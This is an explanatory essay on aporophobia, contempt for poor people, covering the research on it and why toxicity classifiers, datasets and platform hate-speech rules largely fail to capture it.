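# Why toxicity classifiers miss contempt for poor people

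## What is aporophobia, and how does a toxicity classifier work?

Aporophobia is rejection, aversion, fear or contempt directed at people because they are poor. The Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina coined the word in the 1990s, and researchers who study online abuse have since adopted it. A toxicity classifier is a model that labels or scores a text by how toxic it is, meaning how offensive, derogatory or demeaning. Website operators use classifiers to decide which posts to hide or send to a human moderator, and social scientists use them to count abuse in collections too large to read. In *Aporophobia*, Kiritchenko, Curto and colleagues (2023) argued that research on toxic language had concentrated on targets such as women, immigrants and ethnic minorities and had mostly ignored poor people.

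### Cortina's concept

The word joins the Greek *áporos*, a person without means, to *phobos*, fear. According to Pérez Zafrilla's *Aporofobia* (2026), Cortina introduced it in a newspaper article in 1995, returned to it in another in 2000, and worked out its philosophical basis only in a 2017 book. Fundéu, a foundation that advises on Spanish usage, named it word of the year for 2017. It has since entered the Spanish Academy's dictionary and Spain's criminal code.

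Cortina thought that "xenophobia" was often the wrong word for how European countries treat foreigners, because they welcome tourists, investors and foreign students but turn away refugees and poor migrants. She argued that the difference is money, or more exactly the expectation of getting something back. She explained this by evolution. Humans lived for most of their history in small groups where survival depended on exchange, so they are inclined to help those who can return the favour. They also tend to shut out whatever disturbs them. On her account, people who appear to have nothing to offer are therefore less likely to be helped and more likely to be shut out.

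The tourist comparison illustrates the idea but is weak evidence, since tourists go home after a short stay. *Disentangling Aporophobia from Xenophobia in Europe* (Valerio Mendoza, Comim and Borsi, 2021) makes the same point and compares migrants with other migrants instead. Across 209 regions in 29 countries, it compares average answers to six European Social Survey questions about immigration with the education of the immigrants living in each region, using education as a proxy for wealth. People rejected migrants less in regions where a larger share of immigrants were highly educated, after controlling for income per head, unemployment, age and other regional traits. A later version covering 126 regions, *Disentangling aporophobia from xenophobia in the EU 15* (2023), found more rejection where more low-educated migrants in low-skilled jobs had arrived.

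That fits Cortina's claim, but regional averages cannot show whom people were rejecting. Educated migrants may also simply prefer to settle in tolerant places.

One experiment avoids both problems. In *How Economic, Humanitarian, and Religious Concerns Shape European Attitudes toward Asylum-Seekers*, Bansak, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2016) showed 18,000 voters in 15 countries a total of 180,000 invented asylum seekers whose nine attributes varied at random. Compared with someone who had been unemployed, voters were about 13 percentage points more likely to accept a former doctor, 9 points more likely to accept a teacher, and 5 to 6 points more likely to accept a farmer or cleaner. This preference for useful applicants fits Cortina's argument, though voters saw a person's occupation and not their wealth. But voters were also about 11 points less likely to accept a Muslim than an otherwise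 similar Christian, a larger gap than the one between a teacher and an unemployed applicant.

Research on Spain, Cortina's own country, suggests that poverty may not fully explain hostility toward migrants. Kustov (2019), in *International Hierarchy and the Limits of Group Threat*, attributes the preference for immigrants from richer countries to a wish to keep ethnic groups in their order of status. If so, a well-paid migrant from a poor country would still have that country's low status. Hellgren and Gabrielli's *Racialization and Aporophobia* (2021) includes an interview with a man from Cameroon who spoke four languages and came third in a test for flight attendants. The airline hired all 13 candidates except him. He said staff told him that the company was not used to working with Black people. A single testimony cannot show how common such cases are, but a lack of anything to offer does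 not explain his rejection.

The evidence therefore supports the moderate version of Cortina's thesis well, that people are less welcoming to foreigners they expect to be poor, but not the strong version, that xenophobia is mostly aporophobia. The psychologist Nick Haslam, who reviewed her book in *Aporophobia* (Social Science Space, 2023), called the strong version far-fetched and preferred to think of prejudices as adding to one another.

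### Contempt for poverty, or for idleness?

Haslam also objected that people divide the poor into deserving and undeserving, and despise only those they blame. This objection matters more to anyone who has to label posts. Haslam cited an Australian study in which poverty itself carried little stigma. Participants judged the working poor no less sympathetically than other workers, but they judged unemployed people more harshly, and those who received unemployment benefits more harshly still.

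If he is right, a post that calls benefit claimants parasites expresses moral disapproval of supposed idleness, not an aversion to poverty. The computer scientists who adopted Cortina's term have not made this distinction. Kiritchenko and colleagues treat the belief that poor people deserve no help as a central part of aporophobia, and they included "on welfare" and "welfare recipients" among the phrases they used to find relevant tweets. This is reasonable for detection, because a reader cannot see a writer's motive and the insult targets the same people whatever the motive. But it means that a count of aporophobic posts partly measures hostility to welfare.

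Pérez Zafrilla defines the concept much more broadly. He argues that most scholars have misread Cortina by taking "poor" to mean short of money. In his reading, a poor person is anyone with nothing to exchange in a given sphere of life. Migrants without a vote are poor in politics, and an unpopular child from a wealthy family is poor in the social life of school. He says the impulse to reject such people comes from the human brain, so everyone has it, including people with no money. His example comes from Lorca's play *The House of Bernarda Alba*, in which a maid, not her rich mistress, drives a beggar from the door.

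The experiment on asylum seekers lends this last point some support, because Bansak and colleagues found that richer and poorer voters had broadly similar preferences. But the wide definition would be useless for labelling, because almost any snub would qualify. It also covers behaviour that leaves no text for a classifier to read. Pérez Zafrilla's example of what he calls "oblique" aporophobia is a grandfather who changes the subject when his friends boast about their grandchildren's careers, because his own grandson waits tables. The datasets discussed below all use the narrower, economic sense of the word.

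### Aporophobia and classism

Classism is prejudice or discrimination based on social class. It overlaps with aporophobia but is broader, because class depends on education, speech, manners and family as well as money. For example, mocking a well-paid electrician's accent is classist but not aporophobic, because the electrician is not poor. Sneering at a former engineer for sleeping in his car is aporophobic because it targets his poverty.

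Research on class bias covers more than contempt for the poor. *SocioEval* (2026), a test of class bias in language models, compares four classes in six pairs, including the upper-middle class with the upper class. Its eight themes range from criminality to etiquette and cultural taste. *SESGO* (2025), a test in Spanish, describes class discrimination in Latin America as a response to markers such as speech, home address and clothing. Vazquez and Lois (2020), in *Prejudice against members of a ridiculed working‐class group*, studied contempt for a group defined by class rather than destitution. Results from such research apply only partly to the poor, because a model that behaves well when comparing middle-class with upper-class manners may still treat homeless people as criminals.

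### What harm do researchers attribute to it?

Kiritchenko and colleagues say that aporophobia harms individuals, anti-poverty policy, and relations between rich and poor countries. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

To show that contempt harms poor people, the paper cites *Voices of the Poor*, a series of publications that gathered the views of poor people in 60 countries. Many described being shunned and looked down on merely for being poor, even by their own communities. Their testimony is good evidence that the experience is widespread. The paper also claims that people absorb the message that they are inferior and then fail because they expect to. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with arguments from the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Axel Honneth rather than with testimony.

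The paper claims that voters and officials who blame the poor for their poverty will not support measures to relieve it. It draws on philosophy and social research, including a 2001 article in the journal *Political Psychology* on how perceived deservingness influences decisions about aid. There is therefore some evidence linking blame to unwillingness to help, but much less linking online contempt to policy. Neither this paper nor its sequel, *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2025), measured whether hostile posts change anyone's view of welfare. The sequel presents a working detector as a way to study how aporophobia relates to economic conditions and policies in different regions, which suggests that much of this work remains to be done.

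The paper also claims that people in rich countries blame developing countries for being poor, and that this attitude hinders fairer deals in trade and finance. This is the weakest of its claims, because the paper supports it with two references and no measurement, and trade negotiators have many other reasons to drive a hard bargain.

### How a classifier learns

A toxicity classifier begins with a collection of texts. One of the largest, the Civil Comments dataset, holds about two million reader comments from English-language news sites, taken without filtering. Most collections are far smaller, and because abuse is rare, their makers often search for it with keywords. The keywords determine which victims appear in the collection, so a search for racial slurs will find few posts about homeless people.

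Next, annotators label the texts, and the classifier learns from their judgements. For Civil Comments, crowd workers judged each comment, and the label records the fraction who found it toxic. Other projects use categories. Curto and colleagues built DRAX, a set of 1,816 English tweets, each labelled as "direct" aporophobia (the writer's own contempt for poor people), "reporting" aporophobia (a description or criticism of other people's contempt), or neither. Two researchers on the project read every tweet. Even with detailed guidelines, they agreed on only 71% of the tweets and had to settle the rest by discussion. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (pure chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.57.

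Developers then take a language model that has already learned general patterns of language from a huge body of text and train it further on the labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. RoBERTa, a model of this type, underlies several public toxicity classifiers. One of them, TweetEval, first trained on 58 million tweets and then on a labelled collection of about 14,000. For each text the model produces a score *p* between 0 and 1, and the training program compares it with the label *y*, which is 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. A common measure of the error is

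loss = −[*y* · ln(*p*) + (1 − *y*) · ln(1 − *p*)]

The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce this loss, and repeats the process over the whole collection. Suppose annotators marked a post that sneers at poor people as harmless, so *y* = 0. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, while a score of 0.1 gives a loss of only 0.11. Training therefore moves the model toward giving such posts low scores, and more labels of this kind strengthen the effect.

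The trained classifier gives each new text a score, and whoever runs it picks a threshold, often 0.5, above which a text counts as toxic. The score is closer to an estimate of how likely annotators would be to object to the text than to a measure of how cruel it is.

### Why accuracy misleads

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 posts are abusive. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier flags 10 posts, 6 of which are abusive. It misses 14 abusive posts and wrongly flags 4 harmless ones. Its accuracy, the share of all posts it got right, is 982 out of 1,000, or 98.2%, barely higher than the 98% that a program would score if it never flagged anything.

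Three other measures are more informative:

- **Recall** is the share of the abusive posts that the classifier flags, here 6 out of 20, or 0.30.
- **Precision** is the share of the flagged posts that are abusive, here 6 out of 10, or 0.60.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.40. It stays low if either one is low.

Now lower the threshold to 0.3, and say that the classifier flags 40 posts, 14 of them abusive.

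| Setting | Flagged | Truly abusive among them | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 98.2% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 40 | 14 | 96.8% | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The classifier now catches more than twice as much abuse, but it also flags 26 harmless posts instead of 4, which lowers its accuracy. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged posts. Wrongly flagging a post does little harm if a moderator reviews it, but much more if it is deleted automatically, because that silences the person who wrote it.

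Precision also depends on how common abuse is in the test collection. If half of the 1,000 posts were abusive, the same classifier at the same threshold would catch about 350 of the 500 abusive posts and wrongly flag about 13 of the rest, for a precision of 0.96 instead of 0.35. Direct aporophobia makes up 29% of the tweets in DRAX because its makers chose topics rich in it. On an ordinary feed, where such tweets are rarer, a much larger share of the flags from a classifier with the same error rates would be false alarms.

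An overall figure can also hide a complete failure on one group. Suppose that 4 of the 20 abusive posts attack poor people and 16 attack others. A classifier that catches 15 of the 16 and none of the 4 has a recall of 0.75, which would satisfy most developers. To see the failure, someone has to compute recall separately for the four posts that attack poor people.

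## What do people say about the poor online?

The hostile posts that researchers have found about poor people make the same few accusations: that they take drugs, commit crimes, are mentally ill or refuse to work. Much of this discussion is about homeless people in North America, and some of it comes from users who dispute the accusations. Unlike DRAX, most of the larger studies recorded what posts mention but not whether the writer agrees, so they measure how often a subject comes up better than they measure contempt.

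### Tweets about the poor and tweets about the rich

Kiritchenko and colleagues collected English tweets from 25 August to 23 November 2022, using twelve search terms such as "poor people", "homeless", "low-income" and "lower class". They did not search for "poor" alone because it would also have matched phrases such as "poor results" and "poor performance". They also left out insults such as "trailer trash" and "scrounger", because people tend to use these against individuals. After removing retweets, tweets with links and any tweet that mentioned both poor and rich people, they had 1.3 million tweets about the poor. For comparison, they collected 1.8 million about the rich, using terms such as "billionaires" and "rich people".

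They then looked for words that were typical of one collection and rare in the other. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word occurs in one collection with how often it occurs overall. For a word *w* and a collection *C*,

PMI(*w*, *C*) = log₂ [ freq(*w*, *C*) × N(*T*) ÷ ( freq(*w*, *T*) × N(*C*) ) ]

Here freq is the number of times the word occurs, N is the total number of words, and *T* is both collections together. A word's score is its PMI for the tweets about the poor minus its PMI for the tweets about the rich.

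Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tweets about the poor contain 1 million words and the tweets about the rich 2 million. "Tent" occurs 400 times in the tweets about the poor and 100 times in the tweets about the rich, so 500 times in 3 million words overall. Counting N in millions:

- PMI(tent, poor) = log₂ [400 × 3 ÷ (500 × 1)] = log₂ 2.4 = 1.26
- PMI(tent, rich) = log₂ [100 × 3 ÷ (500 × 2)] = log₂ 0.3 = −1.74
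- Score = 1.26 − (−1.74) = 3.00

The overall frequencies cancel out, so the score depends only on the ratio of the word's rates in the two collections. "Tent" occurs 400 times per million words in one collection and 50 times per million in the other, which is 8 times as often. Since 2³ = 8, its score is 3.

In the real data, the 100 highest-scoring words had scores from 3.32 to 9.18, which means they were 10 to 580 times as frequent in tweets about the poor. Many concern drugs ("druggies", "crackheads", "junkies", "meth", "heroin") or filth ("feces", "urine", "defecating"), and the list also includes "schizophrenic". "Euthanasia" made the list because many users feared it would become a way to end poor people's suffering, while some favoured it.

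But many words on the list are not abusive, including "blankets", "shelters", "outreach" and the names of cities such as Portland and Seattle. Some words come from the news of those months. "Favre" is Brett Favre, a retired American football player then in the headlines over misspent welfare money in Mississippi, and "dera", "sacha" and "sauda" make up the name of an Indian religious organisation. The list also contains very little about poor people who have homes. Words about street homelessness rose to the top because "homeless" was one of the search terms, and people have little reason to mention tents or sidewalks when tweeting about billionaires.

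To see what users were saying with these words, the researchers took a random 600,000 sentences from the tweets about the poor and ran a program called BERTopic. It converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups sentences whose numbers are close together, and leaves out those that fit nowhere. It produced 142 topics. Many were ordinary political or charitable subjects, such as affordable housing, taxes, free meals and the Christian duty to help the poor. Others portrayed poor people as addicts, drunks, criminals or expendable, or expressed fear of them. The paper gives the size of five topics that contained or discussed such views:

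| Topic | Tweets |
|---|---|
| Drugs and mental illness | 9,705 |
| Crime and police | 5,807 |
| War and military recruitment | 1,687 |
| Alcohol | 882 |
| Fear | 680 |

Together these five topics make up about 3% of the sample. That share is not an estimate of how common contempt is, because it leaves out other hostile topics and includes many tweets that are not hostile. For example, one sample tweet in the war topic accuses the military of preying on poor people.

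Kiritchenko and colleagues argue that even a tweet such as "not all homeless people are drug addicts" is indirect evidence of the stereotype, since people seldom deny a belief that nobody holds. Such tweets are fair evidence that the stereotype exists, but they cannot show how many people hold it.

### How lopsided are the associations?

Brate, van Erp and van den Bosch (2024), in *A Bayesian Quantification of Aporophobia and the Aggravating Effect of Low–Wealth Contexts*, measured these associations on Reddit. They searched 266 million comments posted between January and May 2015, using nearly the same search terms for each group, and found 215,405 comments about poor people and 258,124 about rich people. They then compared how often each set touched on ten subjects they presumed to be stigmatising.

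On the subject of mental illness, for example, phrases such as "mentally ill" appeared in 3,331 comments about the poor (1.55%) and 359 about the rich (0.14%), a rate about 11 times as high for the poor. The researchers read 50 comments on each subject to check that the phrases meant what they seemed to, and allowed for the uncertainty. For the four most lopsided subjects, they read further samples to see how often a comment applied the subject to poor or rich people themselves. For mental illness, 39 of 50 comments about the poor did so, compared with 16 of 50 about the rich.

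| Subject | How many times as common in comments about the poor | The same, counting only comments that apply it to the people themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Mental illness | 9.0 to 13.2 | 14.3 to 51.0 |
| Drug testing | 6.8 to 14.3 | 14.9 to 58.0 |
| Addiction | 5.4 to 8.8 | 7.9 to 22.5 |
| Heroin | 3.0 to 4.6 | 4.5 to 12.5 |
| Obesity | 1.9 to 2.7 | not estimated |
| Prison | 1.2 to 1.7 | not estimated |

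Under the researchers' assumptions, each range has a 99% probability of containing the true ratio. The associations with mental illness and drugs are clearly strong. The association with prison is surprisingly weak, perhaps because Reddit users also argue about whether rich people escape it.

It is harder to tell whether the associations are contemptuous. Brate and colleagues found that "homeless" accounted for nearly all the links with mental illness, addiction and heroin, and that the drug-testing comments were about people on welfare. A comment that opposes drug tests for claimants counts the same as one that demands them. Mental illness is also more common among homeless people than among housed people, so mentioning the two together is not in itself prejudiced.

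The same paper tested a suggestion by Kiritchenko and colleagues that poverty aggravates other prejudices. It used three models, each with different assumptions about what causes what, to test whether mentions of poverty made stigmatising subjects more likely in comments about Black people. Two models showed a weak effect for words about the police, and one of those also showed a weak effect for prison. The third showed no effect. Only 629 comments mentioned Black people, poverty and the police together, and in a sample of 50 of them, 38 discussed the police targeting Black people. Critics of the police discuss that subject as well as prejudiced people, so the test does little to support or refute the suggestion.

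In an earlier study, *Are AI systems biased against the poor?*, Curto, Jojoa Acosta and colleagues (2022) compared the words "rich" and "poor" themselves, using word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, computed so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. In ready-made embeddings built from Google News, Twitter and Wikipedia, they measured the angle between "poor" or "rich" and each of 262 favourable and unfavourable words, where a smaller angle means a closer association. In the Google News embeddings, "substandard" was 1.03 radians from "poor" and 1.50 from "rich". The difference, 0.48, was the highest bias score of any unfavourable word. "Contempt" scored 0.06 and "hate speech" 0.02.

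Curto and colleagues acknowledge a problem with that ranking, which is that "poor" also means bad. People call poor work "substandard", "dreadful" and "mediocre". The researchers also checked 166 neutral words, such as the names of plants and planets, and only four had a score as large as 0.1. But these words have nothing to do with either poverty or quality, so the check cannot separate the two meanings of "poor". The study is therefore weak evidence about attitudes to poor people. An earlier paper, Rozado's *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2020), had already found class bias in embeddings, reporting negative associations with middle- and working-class status.

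### Crime and poverty in eight countries

*The Crime of Being Poor* (Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of a single stereotype. It uses tweets from the same three months, found with the same search terms, but splits them into sentences and sorts these by country, mostly using the locations users gave in their profiles. There are 486,281 sentences from eight countries where English is an official or majority language, and two thirds of these sentences come from the United States.

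The researchers measured what share of these sentences linked poverty with crime. A sentence counted if it referred to the belief that poor people are more likely to break the law, or if it said that the law treats poor people more harshly, for instance by jailing those who cannot afford bail. Criticism counted too, so a tweet saying that poor people steal instead of getting a job and a tweet complaining about bylaws against the homeless would both add to a country's total.

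Half a million sentences were too many to label by hand, so the researchers had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, label them using written instructions and a few examples. They first tested it on 400 random sentences, 50 from each country, that two of the researchers had already labelled. GPT-3.5 reached an F1 score of 0.67, while two open models, Llama 2 and Flan-T5, scored no higher than 0.44.

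| Country | Sentences | Share that GPT-3.5 labelled as linking poverty and crime |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 326,993 | 9.1% |
| Canada | 32,978 | 7.6% |
| Kenya | 3,378 | 5.4% |
| Australia | 9,698 | 5.0% |
| South Africa | 7,729 | 4.9% |
| United Kingdom | 80,947 | 4.8% |
| Nigeria | 10,529 | 4.7% |
| India | 14,029 | 2.6% |

These percentages are probably too high. In the 400 random sentences, the researchers themselves found only 12 (3%) that made the link, while the eight percentages in the table average 5.5%. GPT-3.5's test results, an F1 of 0.67 and an accuracy of 97%, also imply that it found at least 10 of the 12 but wrongly flagged 8 to 12 others, so about half of its flags were false alarms. False alarms at the same rate in every country would not produce the gap between the United States and India, but 50 test sentences per country are too few to rule out differences in the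 rate that could reorder the countries in the middle of the table.

Curto and colleagues compared the percentages with each country's rates of poverty, crime, inequality and unemployment, and they match poorly. South Africa has the most crime, inequality and unemployment of the eight countries, yet its users linked poverty with crime about half as often as Americans did. India has more poverty than the United States and similar inequality and unemployment, yet its users made that link least often.

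This comparison of eight countries was made by eye, without a statistical test, and it leaves out homelessness, an obvious possible explanation. None of the measures counts homelessness, and the poverty measure counts only people living on less than $2.50 a day, which hardly anyone in the United States or Canada does. Yet the North American tweets were about homelessness. When the researchers ran BERTopic on the flagged sentences, the largest shares from the United States and Canada fell into topics in which users called homeless people criminals and addicts, said that homelessness was or should be illegal, or urged the authorities to clear people off the streets. In sentences from Nigeria, Kenya and India, users more often complained that laws apply only to the poor, and in many British ones they accused the government of punishing poverty.

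The American 9.1% and the Nigerian 4.7% therefore measure different things, and the gap in actual contempt is probably wider than the table shows. The researchers speculate that Americans and Canadians see their countries as lands of opportunity and so blame people who fail there. This is plausible, but a rise in visible street homelessness would produce many of the same tweets.

Treating every link between poverty and crime as a bias is also a problem, because the two are correlated. The paper cites American research in which children from the poorest tenth of families were 20 times as likely to be in prison in their early thirties as children from the richest tenth. The same research found that one in ten boys from the poorest families was in prison at age 30, so nine in ten were not. The labels do not distinguish between citing the correlation, which is reporting a fact, and assuming that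 a poor stranger is a thief, which ignores the nine in ten.

### Who gets the blame?

Drugs and street crime dominate the findings on Twitter and Reddit partly because the search terms returned so many posts about homelessness. A broader search finds different stereotypes. *ACID* (Muti, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 1.15 million YouTube and Twitter texts about people of lower socioeconomic status, a broader group than the destitute, from 14 English-speaking countries. It examines which stereotypes people invoke, whether they blame individuals or the structure of society for low status, and whether they portray people of low status offensively.

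When users on either platform explained low status, they mostly held individuals responsible for it. Across the countries, the stereotypes centred on dependency, laziness and ignorance, and often had a moral tone.

This finding bears on Haslam's objection that people despise the poor for supposed idleness and not for poverty. It fits his view because dependency and laziness are both complaints about people who do not work, although ignorance is a different kind of complaint. It cannot show whether the same writers would respect a poor person with a job. They may assume that anyone poor must be idle.

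Muti and colleagues describe a stigma with a shared structure across countries, whereas the study of crime found sharp national differences. The two results are compatible because a Nigerian user can complain that the courts only punish the poor and still think that poor people are lazy. The study of crime would pick up only the complaint.

### From posts to public opinion

None of these studies can show what the public thinks of poor people, first because of who posts. Kiritchenko and colleagues note that few Americans on low incomes used Twitter, so most of what they collected came from people talking about a group they didn't belong to. In *Beyond the stats*, Bose, Lupo and colleagues (2024) compared US counties and found that the amount of social media discussion of poverty was unrelated to how poor a county was, although people's perception of poverty did rise with actual poverty.

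In *Lady and the Tramp Nextdoor*, Iqbal, Ghafouri and colleagues (2023) studied 2.6 million posts on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours that checks its users' addresses by mail. In the United States, people in the richest 20% of neighbourhoods discussed crime about 1.6 times as much as people in the rest, even though crime was 1.24 times as common in the poorer ones. The pattern was the same in Britain. A large number of posts about crime may therefore reflect the worries of well-off people more than how much crime there is or what most residents believe.

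The choice of search terms distorts the picture further. The Twitter studies left out slurs, so they missed the crudest abuse. They also missed contemptuous posts about food stamps or ghettos that never mention poor people, an omission that Kiritchenko and colleagues acknowledge. The word "homeless", meanwhile, brought in many posts about tents, shelters and city councils. All the percentages are shares of posts that already mention poor or rich people, and such posts are rare. The terms for poor people matched fewer than one in a thousand of the Reddit comments that Brate and colleagues searched. And a study in English is weak evidence about India or Kenya, where many people argue in other languages.

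A better-built collection could fix some of this. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, filtered 17 years of Reddit down to 527 million posts about race, sexuality, age, disability, weight and skin tone. Human checks found that less than 10% of the posts were irrelevant. The corpus does not cover social class, but the method is public, so others could add it. Even then, they warn, the labels describe language and not the attitudes behind it, and the choice of software can decide the result. When they ran three standard sentiment tools on identical posts, one rated 20% negative and another 64%.

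## Do definitions of hate speech cover poor people?

Most definitions of hate speech do not cover poor people. Governments, platforms and dataset makers usually define it as abuse aimed at people for a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, and they rarely include poverty. In the versions compared below, the rules that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and X apply to users' posts all list caste, but none lists class, poverty or homelessness. Spain's criminal code and TikTok's rules for advertisers do cover contempt for the poor.

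### How a definition becomes a label

One tweet in DRAX calls for putting homeless people in jail and starting work camps, and the annotators labelled it direct aporophobia. Annotators working from a list of protected characteristics would have to mark it as not hateful, however cruel they found it, because homelessness is not on the list. The Civil Comments annotators had no such list and looked for "general incivility that would likely prompt users to leave the discussion" (quoted in Kiritchenko and colleagues), so their label would depend on how they expected other readers to react.

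More careful annotators would not keep a classifier from learning the list-based label, because "not hateful" is correct under that definition.

Kiritchenko and colleagues left datasets labelled only for hate speech out of their search for aporophobic examples because, they report, none of the existing ones included poor people as a target in its definition. Among datasets built around particular victims, they found only one that covered poor people, a 2020 collection of patronising and condescending language by Pérez Almendros and colleagues. But condescension often takes the form of pity, so that collection is a bad guide to contempt.

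A general definition of toxicity can include poor people, but it does not ensure that annotators will think of them. The Civil Comments test has a specific weakness because an insult is most likely to drive away the people it targets. If few homeless people read the comments on news sites, an insult to them may drive nobody away.

### What the platforms forbid

Curto and colleagues say in a footnote to the DRAX paper that some aporophobic posts count as hate speech under platform policies, but most do not. They give no figures, but the policies support their claim.

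The table compares Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy as of October 2026, YouTube's *Hate speech policy* and X's rules as of July 2026, and two sets of TikTok rules. TikTok attached its guidelines for users' posts to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) and set out its rules for advertisers in *Discrimination, Harassment, and Bullying* (2026).

| Rules | Class or socioeconomic status | Poverty | Homelessness | Caste |
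|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | No | No | Yes |
| YouTube | No | No | No | Yes |
| X | No | No | No | Yes |
| TikTok, users' posts | No | No | No | Yes |
| TikTok, advertisements | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The row for TikTok users' posts describes guidelines that took effect in September 2025. TikTok announced that it would replace them on 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), which tracks changes to the text.

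Definitions of hate speech miss contempt for poor people more because of which groups they list than because of what they count as an attack. Meta forbids users to call a protected group dirty, stupid, mentally ill or criminal, with some exceptions, or to argue for jailing its members. Tweets in DRAX do all of this to homeless people except call them stupid. One complains that they swarm public transport and force everyone to breathe in their body odour, and another calls them mentally unwell junkies. If homelessness were a protected characteristic, Meta's existing rule would forbid both tweets.

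It would not clearly forbid everything that the DRAX annotators labelled as direct aporophobia. One such tweet calls alcohol the drink of the poor and frustrated. Meta's examples of insults include neither drinking nor laziness, although the list is open-ended. TikTok has a milder sanction for stereotypes that may demean a protected group. It keeps them out of its recommended feed and hides them from younger users, but does not delete them.

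Other rules do give poor people some protection. All four companies forbid threats of violence against anyone. TikTok also forbids harassment, so a homeless man whom users mock by name has a stronger claim to protection than homeless people as a group.

Protections for other characteristics cover some poor people too. A post that attacks poor migrants as a burden on the state may break YouTube's and TikTok's rules because both protect immigration status. Meta protects migrants only from its most serious category of attack, which includes comparing people to vermin. These differences affect many posts, since 57% of the DRAX tweets in the immigrants and refugees topic were direct aporophobia.

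Meta gives occupation some protection, but only when a post also mentions a characteristic on its protected list. It also bans referring to Dalits, the people at the bottom of the Indian caste system, as menial labourers. Meta therefore allows users to sneer at menial labourers in general, but not to demean Dalits by calling them that.

### Why is poverty missing from the lists?

YouTube says it based its protected groups on existing laws and on advice from experts in civil rights and hate speech. Kiritchenko and colleagues also cite the law to explain the datasets, saying that socioeconomic status does not legally define a protected group.

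This is too broad as a general statement about law. The DRAX paper itself cites the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty that forbids discrimination on grounds including social origin. But the treaty's separate clause on advocating hatred covers only national, racial and religious hatred. A dataset maker who starts from hate-speech law will therefore find a shorter list of protected grounds than one who starts from discrimination law.

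TikTok appears to include "socio-economic or cultural background" in its list of protected attributes for advertisements but not in its list for users' posts. It says that the list for posts draws on international human rights standards, and that the list for advertisements comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and international conventions. A company can more easily enforce a broad rule on advertisers, who are fewer than users and have less claim to speak freely on its site. The advertising list therefore shows that TikTok is willing to write such a rule, but not that moderators could apply it to ordinary posts.

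Platforms also change their lists. TikTok once added "tribe", as Bizcommunity reported. YouTube removed the words "gender identity", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube's removal of "gender identity" from hate speech rules* (2025). A dataset built on one of these lists may therefore soon be out of date.

### Spain's exception

In 2021 Spain added aporophobia and social exclusion to article 22.4 of its Criminal Code, which lists discriminatory motives that make a crime more serious. Kiritchenko and colleagues describe Spain as the first country to name aporophobia in such a list. If someone beats a man for being poor, a court can impose a heavier sentence because of that motive.

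The article applies only when someone has committed a crime. It does not by itself make a contemptuous post illegal, so it gives annotators little help in deciding whether a tweet about welfare claimants is hateful. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite no cases decided under it, and its presence in the code does not show that courts use it often or that it deters anyone.

Platforms could learn from the Spanish wording, which refers to contempt for poor people. TikTok's advertising rule refers to socioeconomic background in general so, read literally, it also protects rich people.

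### Should socioeconomic status be a protected characteristic?

Olivier De Schutter, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, argued in 2022 that governments should outlaw discrimination against poor people as they outlaw racism and sexism. His proposal was about areas like jobs and housing more than online posts, but the same reasoning can apply to posts, because poor people experience contempt as a group and most cannot simply stop being poor.

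To support the second point, Kiritchenko and colleagues say that social mobility is as low as 7% in the United States and Europe, and that the overwhelming majority of poor people were born into poverty. The 7% is hard to interpret because they do not say what kind of move it measures. Mobility studies often measure how many children from the poorest fifth of families reach the richest fifth, but a person can escape poverty without rising nearly that far.

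The DRAX paper makes the more careful claim that most poor people in North America were either born poor or became poor through circumstances they could not control, such as illness, disability, divorce, old age or low wages. By this account, poverty is not always fixed at birth, but most poor people did not choose it.

Poverty may count as a protected attribute under TikTok's definition, although platforms could object that it is not part of who a person is. The definition covers attributes that people are born with, that are immutable, or that would cause severe psychological harm if someone were forced to change them or attacked because of them. Poverty is neither inborn nor immutable, and few poor people would be harmed by being made richer, but being attacked for poverty can cause serious distress.

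The platforms already protect some groups whose defining trait can change or was chosen. Meta and X protect people with serious diseases, some of whom will recover. YouTube protects veterans, many of whom chose to enlist. The objection that poverty can change is therefore weak unless the platforms would also stop protecting these groups.

A second objection is that class is hard to define. *Impoverished Language Technology* (Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy, 2024) explains why, though it argues that researchers should pay more attention to class. People's view of their own class may not match their income, education or occupation, and the paper estimates that measuring someone's socioeconomic status accurately takes at least four questions. It also describes the Great British Class Survey, which used more than 160,000 responses to divide the British population into seven classes, from an elite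 to a "precariat".

This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know the class of the person writing. It matters much less to a moderator, who can recognise that a post attacks people for being poor without checking anyone's income. YouTube already takes this approach with other groups. It forbids shouting at someone that members of a protected group are pests, whether or not the target belongs to that group.

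The definition must still specify which groups it covers. "Homeless people" is fairly clear, but "lower class" also includes people who are not poor. A rule about socioeconomic status would also protect the rich, and many users would object to that. Twitter, now X, consulted the public on a rule protecting "identifiable groups". *Updating our rules against hateful conduct* (Twitter, 2019) reports that respondents found the phrase too broad. They wanted to be able to keep using the language it would ban about political groups, hate groups and others that are not marginalised. Naming poverty, as Spain did, would avoid most of this difficulty.

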